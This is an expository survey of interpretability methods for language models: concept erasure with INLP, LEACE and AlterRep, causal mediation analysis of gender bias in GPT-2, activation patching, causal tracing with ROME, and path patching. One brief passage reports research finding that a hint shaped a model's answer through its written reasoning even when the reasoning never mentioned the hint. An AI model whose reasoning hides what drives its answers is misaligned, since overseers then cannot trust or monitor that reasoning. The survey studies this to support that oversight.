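Erasure can also remove properties that merely correlate with the target. Elazar et al. give the example of a word's position in the sentence, which correlates with its grammatical role. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that the problem arises even under ideal conditions. Suppose that one part of the representation carries only the property to be erased and is enough to predict it perfectly, while another part carries only what the main task needs. If the main-task features also separate the examples nearest the probe's decision boundary, using them widens the margin between the classes, so a probe trained to maximise that margin will give them some weight.

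Removing the probe's direction then mixes the two. For instance, suppose the first number in a representation encodes profession, the second encodes gender, and a job classifier uses only the sign of the first. A perfect gender probe would have weights (0, 1), but correlation in the data tilts them to (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out this direction moves a man at (1, 2) to (−0.32, 0.24) and a woman at (1, −2) to (1.6, −1.2). The classifier gave them the same profession before the projection but now gives them different ones, so the attempted erasure has made its output depend on gender.

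Kumar and his co-authors tested this on classifiers trained so that they did not use the property at all, so erasing it should have made no difference. In one dataset, the task was to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words. INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing whenever the property and the task correlated. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that all these classifiers used the property.

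The random control doesn't detect this error, since random directions don't tend to align with the correlated features. The selectivity control might, but only if fine-tuning doesn't repair the damage in some other way. The BERT result for coarse part of speech is therefore evidence that the model uses part of speech or something closely correlated with it in the text.

A more precise eraser doesn't remove the ambiguity either. To hide part of speech from all linear classifiers, it has to remove its correlation with every linear feature of the representation, including the features that encode position. A newer method, SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) compares with other erasers, hides the property but preserves the representation's covariance with the labels of the main task. This protects task information only if someone has specified the task beforehand.

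### Erasing a property in one step

The damage from repeated projection is easier to avoid. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) replaced the trained classifiers with averages. Their method, mean projection, removes the direction between the average representations of the two classes. One such projection hid gender in word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining structure less.

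Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any of the usual convex measures of error, if and only if every class has the same mean representation. Equal means are sufficient because, with a convex error measure, replacing each representation with the mean of its class never increases a linear classifier's average error. If all the means are equal, the classifier then receives the same input every time and can only make a constant guess.

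Many transformations make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least, as measured by the average squared distance. It first rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and none are correlated. It then finds the component that correlates with the labels, converts that component back to the original scale, and subtracts it:

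LEACE(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean, W does the rescaling, W⁺ undoes it, and P keeps only the part that correlates with the labels.

The four words from the earlier example show the difference. The noun mean is (1, 2) and the verb mean is (−1, −2).

| Method | Nouns move to | Verbs move to | Average squared distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 9 |
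| Mean projection | (0.8, −0.4) and (−0.8, 0.4) | (−0.8, 0.4) and (0.8, −0.4) | 8.2 |
| LEACE | (0, −2) and (0, 2) | (0, 2) and (0, −2) | 5 |

All three methods make nouns and verbs indistinguishable. INLP also gives every word the same representation, while the other two preserve some difference between words in the same class, and LEACE preserves more of it.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the original BERT experiments with each method. The table gives word-prediction accuracy with the words visible, then the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. The original accuracy was again 94.12%.

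| Property | INLP (random) | Mean projection (random) | LEACE (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 (90.21) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |

With INLP, removing random directions now did more harm than erasing the property for two of the three properties. Fine part of speech had passed this random control in the original experiments but failed it here. Dobrzeniecka and her co-authors attribute the change to random variation in how many rounds INLP needs. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions instead of several hundred, and all three properties passed the control with these methods.

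The conclusion that BERT uses grammatical information therefore still holds, but the loss from erasing dependency labels falls from about 87 points to 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Fine part of speech, rather than dependency labels, now has the largest effect. Even the two better methods differ by a factor of two on dependency labels, so none of these numbers on its own measures how important syntax is to BERT.

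The random control is also easier to pass than it looks, because it matches the number of directions removed but not how far the representations move. In the masked setting, Dobrzeniecka et al. found that the average cosine similarity to the original representations (1 means that the direction hasn't changed) was 0.81 after mean projection of dependency labels, compared with 0.97 after random removal. The larger change could account for part of the gap in accuracy. The experiments covered only BERT and three properties, and the reported figures come from single runs.

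The choice of eraser also affects which layer appears to matter most. Belrose and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from each layer of BERT in turn. The effect was largest at layer 6 with INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, and at layer 11 with LEACE, which removed 17.

### Setting the property to another value

An experimenter can also change a property instead of erasing it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for this called AlterRep. It uses the directions that INLP finds, but instead of deleting a representation's component along each direction, it gives that component the sign that belongs to the chosen class. It can also multiply the components by a constant to strengthen the effect. With a constant of 1, the noun at (1, 4) in the earlier example moves to (−1, −4),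 the position of one of the verbs, whereas INLP moved it to (0, 0), where there was no word.

Changing a property also allows a more specific prediction than erasing it. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" has to agree with "skater", because it stands outside the relative clause "the officers love". If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, encoding the masked verb as inside the clause should make "are" more likely, and encoding it as outside should make "is" more likely. Neither change should affect the verb's number when both nouns are singular or both are plural.

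The results partly matched the prediction. Encoding the verb as inside the clause raised the probability of error by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Encoding it as outside lowered that probability by at most 2 points, at layer 6, from a baseline of only 8%. Among sentences that BERT originally got wrong, it fell by up to 16 points. Sentences with matching nouns or no relative clause showed no significant change, and random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. Probes could find the clause boundaries at every layer, but only changes to the middle layers had the expected effect.

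General damage to the representation could explain a fall in accuracy after erasure. It does not easily explain errors that rise only when the two nouns differ in number and fall when the verb's representation is pushed in the opposite direction. However, AlterRep's directions may still reflect correlated properties, because they come from the same kind of probe that erasure uses.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches directly. They intervened on the number of a sentence's subject and used separately trained probes to score the result. Completeness measures whether the property reached its intended state, which is the new value for a change and complete uncertainty for an erasure. Selectivity here means how little another property changed, in this case the number of a nearby noun. Reliability is the harmonic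 mean of the two, which is low if either is low. These are the scores for BERT's final layer, with each method at its best setting:

| Method | Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Sets a new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets a new value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

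INLP and AlterRep used the same classifiers in this comparison, so the difference comes from what they did with the directions. Canby et al. suggest that erasing does worse because an erased representation corresponds to no possible input. "The boy" can become "the boys", but every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural. The scoring probes were also not trained on anything like an erased representation, which may have lowered the completeness scores of the erasing methods. Whichever explanation is right, a neutral-sounding baseline can be further from the model's normal representations than the opposite value would be.

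AlterRep's advantage held only in the last three layers. In layers 1 to 9, FGSM and two similar methods were more reliable, which suggests that BERT represents grammatical number less linearly there. The comparison covered one model and one grammatical task, and it left out patching along a subspace, a related approach that takes the new value from another run instead of computing it from a probe.

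### Beyond BERT

Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech from larger models that predict the next token. Because LEACE does so little damage, they could apply it at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the erasers from the first layer to the last, since erasing a property from one layer changes the activations in the next. The table gives prediction error in bits per byte of text, so lower is better. SAL is an older eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between features.

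| Model | No change | Random removal | LEACE | SAL | Word frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The paper takes this as strong evidence that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, and notes that SAL alone would have exaggerated the effect. LEACE may exaggerate it too. The last column shows the error of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. After scrubbing with LEACE, both Pythia models in the table had a higher error than this predictor. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use the context, so some of the error probably comes from pushing the later layers into states they can't handle.

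The newest work questions what should be erased as well as how. LEACE makes the class means equal across a whole dataset, but they can still differ within parts of it. *Null It Out* already warned that gender might be hidden among all the people in a dataset and still be detectable among the nurses. This can happen when gender differences among the nurses and among the surgeons point in opposite directions and cancel out overall. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* addresses this problem for embeddings that many applications share, and considers the stricter condition that the property be hidden within each group the task distinguishes. An experimenter therefore has to decide which examples the property should be hidden among.

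## How much of an input's effect passes through one component?

Amnesic probing can show that a model relies on a property, but not how a particular change to the prompt reaches the output. If replacing "nurse" with "man" switches the model's output from "she" to "he", thousands of activations change too. Causal mediation analysis takes one component or group of components, called the mediator, and splits the effect of the change into the part that passes through the mediator and the part that doesn't.

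### A drug, a headache and an aspirin

The method comes from epidemiology. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates it with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. A trial that compares treated with untreated patients measures the drug's total effect, including whatever the extra aspirin does. But a manufacturer who hopes to remove the side effect needs to know whether the drug would still work without the extra aspirin.

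A small total effect can also hide a direct harm. In another of Pearl's examples, a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. The direct harm and indirect benefit could largely cancel out.

To separate the two, let Y(a, M(b)) be the outcome when the input is a but the mediator M has the value it would have had under input b. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, then

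total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

natural direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

natural indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

The last two are nested counterfactuals, meaning that one what-if question contains another. For the direct effect, the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as he would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, he goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as he would have taken with it.

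They are "natural" because the mediator takes the value it would have had under one of the two conditions. A researcher could instead give everyone the same dose of aspirin and measure the drug's effect, which Pearl calls the controlled direct effect. The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when he takes the drug, and the drug works for him only in combination with aspirin. His natural direct effect is zero, because he would have taken no aspirin without the drug, but his controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is nonzero. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding other variables constant never blocks the direct path.

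### Why networks are easier to study than patients

Natural effects are hard to measure in people. To find a drug's direct effect on a treated patient, a doctor would need to know how much aspirin the patient would have taken without the drug, and then give him the drug with that amount of aspirin. The untreated group in a randomised trial doesn't provide this information, because it consists of other people. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) showed that even a crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

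Pearl gives one sufficient set of assumptions. Among patients with the same background characteristics, a person's response to the drug at each aspirin dose must be independent of how much aspirin that person would take without the drug. This is a "cross-world" assumption, because it connects what would happen to someone with the drug to what would happen to the same person without it. Naimi (2014) reviews the long dispute among statisticians over whether such quantities have a clear interpretation.

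Neural networks avoid the measurement problem because an experimenter can run one on the same prompt as often as necessary, and one run doesn't affect the next. She can record a neuron's activation on one prompt and write it into a run on another, which produces the nested counterfactual directly. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to study gender bias in language models, mainly in several sizes of GPT-2.

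### "The nurse said that"

Vig and his co-authors measured how strongly the model prefers the pronoun that goes against the stereotype. For "The nurse said that", they divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she".

| Prompt | "he" | "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

They express each effect as a proportion of the original ratio, so the total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. (The unrounded ratios give 93.8.)

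Measuring the direct and indirect effects of one neuron takes one more run for each. For the indirect effect, the prompt is still "The nurse said that", but the experimenter sets the neuron to the activation it had at the word "man". Researchers now also call this activation patching. For the direct effect, the prompt is "The man said that", but the neuron keeps the activation it had at "nurse". The table adds made-up ratios for these two runs.

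| Prompt contains | Neuron's activation comes from | Ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | nurse | 0.14 | – |
| nurse | man | 0.21 | 0.5 (indirect) |
| man | nurse | 8.73 | 61.4 (direct) |
| man | man | 13.1 | 92.6 (total) |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 61.9, which leaves about a third of the total effect unaccounted for. In general, the two effects don't have to add up to the total, so the gap is not a calculation error.

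### When do the effects add up?

A different sum always works. Subtract Y(x′, M(x)) from the total effect and add it back:

total effect = [Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))] + [Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x))]

The first bracket is the direct effect. The second is what the output loses when the input stays at x′ and only the mediator goes back to its original value. The indirect effect of the reverse change, from x′ to x, is the same quantity with the opposite sign. Therefore

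total effect = direct effect − indirect effect of the reverse change

In the example, the ratio rises by 12.96 in total and by 8.59 in the direct run. Returning the neuron to its "nurse" value in the "man" run lowers the ratio by 4.37, and 8.59 + 4.37 = 12.96. The identity holds for differences like these, but it fails if one divides the reverse effect by its own starting ratio of 13.1, because the effects then have different denominators.

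The direct and indirect effects of the same change add up only if moving the mediator has the same effect whichever input the model is reading. Otherwise the sum is off by the interaction:

interaction = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) + Y(x, M(x))

In a linear model the interaction is always zero, because reversing a change exactly reverses its effect. But in an example by Pearl and Mackenzie, retold in *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates*, the interaction accounts for a drug's entire benefit. The drug activates certain proteins, then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero.

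Small changes in activations can make a nonlinear model look additive. Suppose the output is the mediator's activation m multiplied by another activation b. If m goes from 1 to 2 and b from 1 to 3, the output rises by 5, with 2 coming from the direct effect, 1 from the indirect effect and 2 from the interaction. If m goes only to 1.1 and b to 1.2, the output rises by 0.32 and the interaction is just 0.02, so its share of the total falls from 40% to about 6%.

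Whether there is an interaction depends on how the output is scored as well as on the model. The made-up neuron multiplies the ratio by 1.5 in both prompts, from 0.14 to 0.21 and from 8.73 to 13.1. The logarithm of the ratio is the logit difference between "he" and "she". On that scale, the direct effect of 4.13 and the indirect effect of 0.41 add up to the total effect of 4.54, so there is no interaction.

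Different papers use different names for these effects. Pearl renamed Robins and Greenland's "pure" direct effect the "natural" direct effect, as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts. Robins and Greenland called the second bracket in the identity above the total indirect effect. Some recent papers on language models call that quantity the natural indirect effect, and call Pearl's natural indirect effect the "pure indirect effect". This section uses Pearl's names.

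### Heads, neurons and gender bias

Vig and colleagues studied neurons with 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, which gave 2,873 sentences like the one about the nurse. For attention heads, they used Winobias and Winogender, two existing sets of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the stereotype that the nurse is the woman, and "was screaming" goes against it. The altered prompt changes only "she" to "he". The mediator is a head's attention weights, which determine how much the head copies from each earlier word.

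In GPT-2 small on Winobias, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest, and intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as intervening on all of them. A network with random weights showed no such pattern. The other 134 heads may still matter, though. Many heads reduced the effect, so intervening on all 144 cancels part of it, and a small selection that leaves those heads out can have as large an effect.

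The sum of the individual heads' effects was close to the effect of intervening on all heads at once. The two differed by 0.7% to 11.3% across the GPT-2 models. The researchers concluded that the heads work largely independently.

Neurons seemed to behave very differently. In GPT-2 small, the separate indirect effects of all neurons added up to 4.0, but changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. This joint effect equals the total effect by definition, because the neurons include everything the model computes at the profession word, so none of the change can bypass them. Vig et al. describe the neurons as synergistic.

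At least some of this synergy comes from measuring effects as changes in a ratio. If 100 neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.05 regardless of what the others did, their separate effects would add up to 5, while their joint effect would be 1.05 to the power of 100, minus 1, or about 130. On the logit scale, these neurons would not interact. The heads' effects could compound less, since the total effect on Winobias was only 0.25 in GPT-2 small. Much of the contrast between independent heads and synergistic neurons may therefore come from the difference in effect size between the two experiments.

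The direct and indirect effects of the heads also added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised the researchers because the model is so nonlinear. To check why, they compared each head's indirect effect at the original pronoun with its effect at the altered one. A line with a slope of 1.04 fitted these pairs across all heads and Winobias sentences (R² = 0.78), so there was little interaction on average.

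Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain this by the choice of prompts. They prove that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the change in input moves the mediator, how far it moves the activations that bypass the mediator, and how sharply the later layers curve. Changing "she" to "he" moves both sets of activations only a little. The near-additivity therefore comes partly from comparing similar prompts, as in the multiplication example, and may not hold for others.

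Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by indirect effect, once at the original input and once at the altered input. The rank correlation between the two was 0.603 on a gender-bias task and 0.996 on a task that changed one word from singular to plural. Small interactions can easily reorder the many heads whose effects are close to zero, which may account for part of the disagreement on the gender-bias task.

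Assuming that the effects add up is therefore risky. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), for example, introduces mediation analysis by dividing the total effect into a sum of direct and indirect effects, which is correct only when the interaction is zero.

### "Man" or "person"?

Vig and his co-authors repeated the experiment on professions with a gender-neutral alternative. They replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they". These are the average total effects:

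| Model | Changed to "man" or "woman" | Changed to "person" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 130.9 | 8.3 |
| GPT-2 small | 112.3 | 7.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 116.0 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 large | 96.9 | 12.5 |

The effects are about 8 to 16 times smaller with "person", and the order of the models changes, with GPT-2 large having the smallest effect in one column and the largest in the other. The location of the effect also depends on the baseline. With the gendered change, the neurons with the largest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer, while with "person" the effect in GPT-2 medium was spread much more evenly over the layers.

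Not all of this can be attributed to the replacement word, because the outcome measure changed too. The original probability of "they" was low but fairly stable. In one template, it ranged from 0.2% to 4.2% across professions, compared with 1.1% to 31.8% for "he". The models may also have used "they" as a plural, as in "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", where "they" refers to other people. Separating the effects of the two changes would take two more experiments, one that replaces "nurse" with "person" but still compares "he" with "she", and one that replaces "nurse" with "man" but scores "they".

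With the gendered baseline, the total effect mixes stereotypes about professions with ordinary knowledge of what "man" means. A model with no stereotype about nurses would give "he" and "she" equal probability after "The nurse said that", but it should still strongly prefer "he" after "The man said that". If it gave "he" 13.1 times the probability of "she" in the second case, as before, the total effect would be 12.1 without any bias. A neuron can therefore have a large indirect effect because it carries either the stereotype or the ordinary knowledge. The Winobias experiment is better in this respect because a model that ignored the stereotypes would have a total effect near zero.

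Dividing by the original ratio also makes the results sensitive to small probabilities. If the model had given "he" a probability of 1.55% instead of 3.1% after "nurse", the total effect would have doubled from about 94 to 189, even though the model's behaviour would hardly have changed. The measure can't fall below −1 but has no upper limit, so a few sentences with tiny denominators can dominate an average.

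The researchers repeated their analyses with three other measures and found similar patterns, including larger effects in larger models, but the size of the increase depended on the measure. From the smallest GPT-2 to the largest, the total effect on Winobias grew from 0.118 to 1.049 when measured as a proportion of the original ratio, but only from 0.358 to 0.456 when measured as the distance between the two probability distributions. Both sets of figures come from a dataset filtered to remove sentences whose total effect was negative or in the lowest quarter of the positive effects. Without the filter, the effect in GPT-2 small falls from 0.249 to 0.115.

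### Mediation analysis since 2025

Researchers have since applied the method to many other behaviours, and several have been more explicit about their baselines. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), the researchers looked for the attention heads that help Llama-3.1-8B translate. They measured how much each head raised the probability of the correct translation relative to the translation of a different source text, using 56 ordered language pairs with 100 samples each. A head that merely copies the source could also score highly, so they repeated the test with the same language on both sides and treated a head as specific to translation only if its effect was higher in actual translation.

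*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) shows how the altered prompt determines which heads appear to matter. The model receives pairs such as "Ann red, Bob blue", then "Ann", and has to answer "red". In one experiment, the researchers reversed the order of the pairs to "Bob blue, Ann red", which leaves the correct answer unchanged. They then copied a head's output from the original prompt into the reordered one. If the head carries the information "first pair", the model should now answer "blue". This effect was concentrated in only two heads, both in layer 0. In a second experiment, on how the model retrieves the answer itself, the effects were spread across heads in layers 2 to 6.

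Differences between tasks can be just as large. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) compares how vision-language models locate an object with how they judge spatial relations. In each of the three models, the two tasks shared only two or three of their ten most important heads. Most heads outside a narrow range of layers had scores near zero, and some scores were negative. These scores are called mediation fractions, but a negative score can't be a share of the total effect. The researchers suggest that some activations interfere with the computation when copied into a run on another image.

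With hundreds of heads to test, some will seem to matter by chance. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) randomly flipped the signs of the measured effects to see how large an effect chance alone could produce, and kept only the heads with larger effects. The paper measured effects on log-probabilities, which avoids the compounding that inflated the joint effect of the neurons in GPT-2.

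Mediators can also be much larger than a head, or lie outside the network's activations. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) treats whole layers, attention blocks, MLPs and single neurons as possible mediators. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the mediator is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The researchers added a hint that a professor favoured a certain answer, then separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the written reasoning. The indirect effect was significant even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint, so looking only for an explicit mention would have missed the reasoning's role in passing it on.

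A mediator's effect also depends on how the rest of the network responds. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) examined indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". The main heads copy the name to the output, and when an experimenter disables them, backup heads take over. Giving the main heads their activations from another prompt therefore lowered the model's score by only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. The researchers also held varying sets of later components at their original activations, so that those components could not compensate. On this measure, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

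## How do activation patching and path patching locate a computation?

To find where a model performs a computation, researchers measure the indirect effects of many components and look for components with large effects. They usually call causal mediation analysis "activation patching" when they use it for this kind of search.

### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure with two prompts about landmarks:

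1. Clean run: run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations.
2. Corrupted run: run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
3. Patched run: run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite one component's activation with the one stored from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Repeat the patched run for every other component of interest.

If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris" in a patched run, the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. To compare components, researchers normalise the effect:

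normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. The normalised effect is (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5, so the patch moved the logit difference halfway back to its clean value. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on the difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Scores can fall outside this range. A patched logit difference of −6 would give −0.25, because the patch moved the difference further from its clean value. The scores of different components don't have to add up to 1, for the same reason that direct and indirect effects don't have to add up to the total effect.

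The numerator is the natural indirect effect of changing the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run is called denoising. The reverse, noising, can pick out different components.

The same procedure has several names. Atticus Geiger and colleagues call it an interchange intervention and use it to test whether a component represents something specific, such as whether one word entails another. "Resample ablation" usually means noising. "Causal tracing" can mean denoising in general or a version that uses random noise, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term.

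### How GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

The version with random noise comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Their clean prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", instead of writing a second prompt. They then restored the residual stream to its clean value, one position and layer at a time.

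Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points (the average total effect). Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject and layer 15, raised the probability by an average of 8.7 points (that state's average indirect effect), nearly half of the total.

Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model computes its prediction there. The effect at the subject was a new finding. In a model like GPT-2, the state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the state at "Needle" can't depend on the words "is in downtown". Any information the model has recalled by that point must concern the Space Needle in general.

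Meng et al. then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the peak effect was 6.6 points for the MLPs and 1.6 for attention. They also restored individual states while holding that token's MLP outputs to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead made no such difference. This suggests that the early states act through the middle MLPs.

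Meng and his co-authors proposed from these results that the middle MLP layers read a representation of the subject and add facts about it to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt. The evidence for a narrow range of layers is weaker than it looks, because Zhang and Nanda found a much lower peak when they replaced the subject with another one instead of adding noise to it.

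### Does tracing show where to edit a fact?

Meng and colleagues tested their proposal with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that its output for the Space Needle encodes, say, Paris instead of Seattle. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This result seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the two results were connected. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each at several layers. For many facts, the largest tracing effects lay outside the layers that people normally edit.

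The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's high success rate may have contributed to this result. It averaged over 96% at every layer Hase and his co-authors tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting representations to zero.

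One response is that Meng et al. conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact, so an edit to one middle layer could succeed even if another had the larger tracing effect. That conjecture doesn't explain why edits also worked well outside the middle layers. Hase et al. suggest that a strong edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute.

Hase and colleagues also defend tracing as a way to show where the model carries information about a fact during a forward pass, whereas an editor needs to know where changing the weights would best alter the output. They credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

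The two experiments also use different baselines. Tracing restores a true fact when the subject in the prompt is noised, while editing inserts a false fact when the subject is intact. Hase et al. tried an edit that made the model give the true answer to the noised prompt, as in tracing. This produced the strongest positive relationship between tracing and editing, but tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variance. An edit's success or failure is therefore poor evidence of whether tracing has found the right layer.

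### From components to paths

When an experimenter patches a component, every later component that reads its output receives the new value. The result shows that the component matters but not which route its effect takes. Path patching restricts the change to chosen routes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised it.

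In a network where B = 2A and C = A + B, if A is 1, then B is 2 and C is 3. Changing A to 0 lowers C by 3. Computing C from the new value of A and the old value of B measures the effect of the direct route. This gives C = 0 + 2 = 2, a fall of 1. To measure the effect of the route through B, we compute B from the new value of A, then compute C from the new value of B and the old value of A. This gives C = 1 + 0 = 1, a fall of 2.

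A slightly larger network shows how patching a node, an edge and a full path differ. Let another component, D = 3B, also read B, and let the output be Y = C + D, which is 9 when A is 1.

| Intervention | What changes | C | D | Y | Fall in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 3 | 6 | 9 | – |
| Node A | B and C both receive A = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Edge A → C | Only C receives A = 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
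| Edge A → B | Only B receives A = 0, but C and D both read the new B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Path A → B → C → Y | C reads the new B, but D reads the old one | 1 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Patching a node changes its value for every component that reads from it. An edge intervention changes what one component receives from another, and the effect can then spread. A full-path intervention specifies the whole route to the output. In this example, the drops along the separate paths (1, 2 and 6) add up to the total drop of 9 because the network is linear.

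Wang et al. implement path patching between a sender head and one or more receivers as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value. Hold all other heads at their clean values, but recompute the MLPs. Record the input that each receiver would get.
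3. Run the clean prompt once more, give the receivers the recorded inputs, and recompute everything after them.
4. Measure how much the logit difference has changed.

Step 2 holds the other heads fixed, which blocks every route from the sender to a receiver that passes through another head. Routes through MLPs remain open, so "direct" here means "not through another head". Because step 3 lets the effect spread after it reaches the receiver, this is an edge intervention in the table's sense.

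Goldowsky-Dill et al. handle full paths by copying the network. Whenever two components use the same output, each gets its own copy of everything that produced it, until each path starts from a separate copy of the input. In the example, this turns Y into A₁ + 2A₂ + 6A₃. Setting A₂ to 0 then changes only the path through B and C. In a language model, the experimenter gives the clean prompt to the paths hypothesized to be important and the corrupted prompt to the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

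They used this to test a well-known account of induction, in which a model that has read "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" predicts "athan". The account says that a head in an early layer marks each token with the one before it, so "athan" is marked "after N". At the second "N", an induction head in a later layer attends to the token with that mark and copies it. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the paths required by this account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the loss, where 0% means no better than giving other text to every path through those heads.

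Adding paths in three steps raised the figure to 73.5%. The added paths let the induction heads use other first-layer heads and match the last few tokens instead of only one. They also accounted for one induction head's tendency to repeat words that had already appeared, whatever came before them. Patching whole heads would not have revealed these differences, since every step used the same two induction heads.

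*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) uses "path patching" more loosely, to mean replacing a head's activation with one from a counterfactual prompt, which is a node intervention.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

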